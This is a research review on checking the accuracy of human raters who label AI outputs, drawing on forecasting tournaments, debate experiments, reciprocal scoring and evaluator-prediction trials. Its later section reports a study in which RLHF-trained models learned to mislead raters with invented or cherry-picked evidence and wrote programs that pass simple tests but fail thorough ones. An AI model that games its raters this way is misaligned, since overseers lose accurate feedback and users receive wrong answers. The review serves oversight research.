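The experts did better on all four, but these results are closer to one observation than to four, because AI improved faster than expected on all of them. The experts did worse on green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50, and it actually cost $7.50. A developer choosing between the two groups would have reached opposite conclusions depending on which subject it used as the test.

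The institute also found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risks. Accurate and inaccurate forecasters gave much the same range of estimates, so choosing the most accurate ones would have done little to settle the disagreement about those risks. The finding doesn't show that short-term skill is useless for long-term forecasts, because nobody knows which long-term estimates are right.

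### Substitutes for an answer key

A developer can test raters on questions that specialists can answer and the raters cannot. GPQA is one source of such questions, since specialists did far better on it than equally qualified people from other fields. The developer gives the raters whatever help they would have at work, such as AI assistants or a debate, and measures how often they reach the specialists' answer.

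Irving and Askell list conditions for a fair test of this kind. The wrong answer must be plausible, the judge must be able to check some facts, and nothing irrelevant should reveal who is lying. In their toy version, two people see a photograph of a cat or a dog and argue about which it is, while the judge sees only the rectangles they draw and the one pixel each reveals. The honest player usually won in informal play. But a judge could also identify the liar by giving each player 15 seconds to name as many details as possible, because people struggle to invent details quickly. An AI system might not, so judges who learned this trick would seem more skilled than they were. Even a perfect test of this kind can only cover questions that specialists can answer.

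Waiting for the answer avoids that limit. A developer can record who judged each program or forecast, then score those raters when a flaw appears or an event happens. But the scores may come after the developer has finished using the labels. Rethink Priorities points out that someone could make hundreds of ten-year forecasts today and learn nothing from them for a decade, and that a single shock such as a pandemic could affect many of them. If a forecaster's errors on 100 questions have a correlation of 0.1 with one another, the results are about as informative as those from nine independent questions.

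The remaining substitute for a checkable answer is the conclusion that an evaluator the developer trusts would reach after careful research. Raters predict that conclusion, and the evaluator then researches a random sample of the questions. Because raters don't know which questions the evaluator will research, they have a reason to make an effort on every one.

*Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* describes a small trial of this idea. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, an independent researcher known for checking the claims in books, picked ten claims about the Industrial Revolution, such as whether Britain's laws favoured industry more than those of continental Europe. She gave a quick first estimate for each. People from a mailing list about forecasting experiments predicted what she would think after more research. She then spent six hours researching eight of the claims. The organisers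 later reran a slightly modified version with online workers, who predicted the verdicts she had already reached.

The mailing-list group's combined forecast scored about as well as giving a 70% chance to something that then happened. The online workers' forecast and Van Nostrand's first estimates both scored about as badly as giving such an event a 5% chance. Each dollar spent on the mailing-list group bought about 73% as much information as a dollar spent on Van Nostrand, while the online workers were worse than useless on this measure.

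This is a poor test of the two kinds of people because the mailing-list group spent more effort and the online workers did not know whose verdicts they were predicting. Van Nostrand also read the mailing-list group's arguments and sources, with their probabilities removed, before reaching her verdicts, so that group may have influenced the answers it was trying to predict. The trial still suggests that some people can predict a careful researcher's conclusions better than the researcher's own first guess does.

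The method saved no money on ten claims, but the cost of the evaluator does not have to grow with the number of questions. At the earlier estimate of $450 per expert judgement of a complex piece of work, judging 50 comparisons would cost $22,500. Spread over 1,000 comparisons, that is $22.50 each, plus the raters' pay. The answer key is also hard to leak because it does not exist until the raters have finished.

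However, the raters are predicting the evaluator's opinion, which can be wrong. If the evaluator trusts any answer with many citations, raters will earn more by predicting that mistake than by correcting it. *Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* suggests also asking raters for their own views. A rater who predicts the evaluator accurately but still disagrees may know something the evaluator does not, and a developer could send those disagreements to a second evaluator.

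### Reciprocal scoring

Reciprocal scoring needs no evaluator. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes dividing forecasters with excellent track records into two teams and paying each person for predicting the other team's median forecast. Organisers can then score a forecast about 2050 within days. Proxy scoring also compares forecasts with other people's, but in reciprocal scoring the organisers openly ask forecasters to predict what others will forecast, and they admit only people who have already proved accurate.

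Paying people to match one another's answers can reward laziness. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie forecasting deaths from pandemics over the next century. They would say zero with no effort, 100 million after a quick search, and 500 million after serious work. They win a prize only if they all give the same answer. If all three say zero, or all three say 100 million, none of them gains by changing. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna will always do the work, and expect to reach her answer if they do it too, then 500 million is the only answer that can win them the prize.

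The method therefore depends on whom the organiser recruits. Karger and colleagues want people who care about their reputation for accuracy, and they would keep team members anonymous to prevent collusion. They would also use large teams, so that people don't ignore a useful source for fear that nobody on the other team has seen it. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding the source, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%.

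These precautions do not remove shared mistakes. In their model, a forecaster cares about the truth with weight α and about matching the others with weight π, and does best by reporting

forecast = (α × own estimate + π × expected forecast of the others) / (α + π)

If everyone has unbiased information, a forecaster's own estimate matches the one they expect from others, and they earn the most by reporting it honestly. Now suppose one forecaster knows that the others share a misconception. This forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that a program is safe and expects the others to say 60%. If π is four times α, the report that earns the most is 54%, which reveals only 6 points of the 30-point disagreement.

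Karger and colleagues acknowledge that agreement between teams "may reflect shared misconceptions". In the 2022 tournament, for example, a superforecaster paid to match other superforecasters would have done well by giving AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-level result on the Mathematical Olympiad, which AI later achieved. Karger and colleagues report earlier research in which people who predicted one another's forecasts were often as accurate as people who predicted events, but that research had to use events with known outcomes. They therefore recommend pairing long-term questions with related ones that resolve soon, and trusting reciprocal scores only as far as they predict real outcomes.

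### When training makes wrong answers convincing

Raters face harder questions than the test contained. Their feedback can also change the model's outputs, because training teaches the model which mistakes they fail to notice.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured this with two small language models. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. The raters were 35 people from Upwork (mostly teachers, writers, editors and students) and 10 engineering and computer science students who knew Python. The researchers trained them on warm-up examples and checked their error rates. Raters had three minutes to judge each answer about a passage and ten to judge each program, and they could run their own tests on the programs.

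| Task | Rise in raters' approval | Raters' error rate before training the model | Error rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, with a reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Passages, with a reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The models' answers were hardly more correct after training, but raters approved of them more often. On passage questions that the model answered wrongly both before and after training, raters accepted 41.0% of the wrong answers before training and 65.1% after it with the first reward model. With the second, acceptance rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. For wrong programs, it rose by 18.3 percentage points. The trained models invented or cherry-picked evidence and wrote programs that were harder to read.

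The programming result is slightly less direct, because that model trained on an imitation of the raters. Raters wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests available. The model learned to write programs that passed simple tests and failed thorough ones. Both models were small by current standards, and the time limits made the raters' job harder. Still, Shapira and colleagues' 2026 proof about sycophancy supports the general mechanism.

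In the worst case, raters choosing between two answers were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. Several selection methods fail at that error rate. With an average accuracy of 41.5%, the factor 2p − 1 in Kurvers and colleagues' formula becomes −0.17, so choosing raters who agree with one another would tend to favour the less accurate ones. The Dawid-Skene method starts from the majority vote, which would often be wrong. Weighting by confidence would not help either, because Wen and colleagues found that raters became more confident in their wrong verdicts.

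A developer that tested these raters on programs from the untrained model would have expected them to be wrong about 31% of the time, but at work they would have been wrong 46% of the time. The ranking of raters may change too, since someone good at spotting clumsy errors may not be good at resisting a fluent argument. Irving and Askell argued in 2019 that researchers should test judges with debaters who have practised winning, because honest debaters may beat unskilled liars and still lose to skilled ones.

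Some of the wrong answers in a rater test should therefore come from the latest trained model, and the developer should replace them after each round of training. This is fairly easy in programming, because a developer can collect programs that pass a few simple tests but fail a thorough set. The rater test should also report separately how often each rater accepts a wrong answer, because a rater who approves everything scores 90% if nine outputs in ten are correct.

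Karger and colleagues propose a measure of explanations that a developer could adapt to choose raters. It compares the accuracy of people's forecasts before and after reading an explanation. Suppose a rater starts at 50%, and any persuasive argument moves them to 80% in favour of its conclusion. Their squared error falls from 0.25 to 0.04 when the argument is honest, but rises to 0.64 when it is misleading. If half the arguments are misleading, reading them raises this rater's average error to 0.34. A better rater would move further for the honest arguments than for the misleading ones.

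Every available rater may fail such a test on some kinds of question. In that case, Irving and Askell advise developers to stop asking raters those questions. The developer would then train the system to say that it does not know, so that it is not rewarded for giving whatever answer raters happen to accept.
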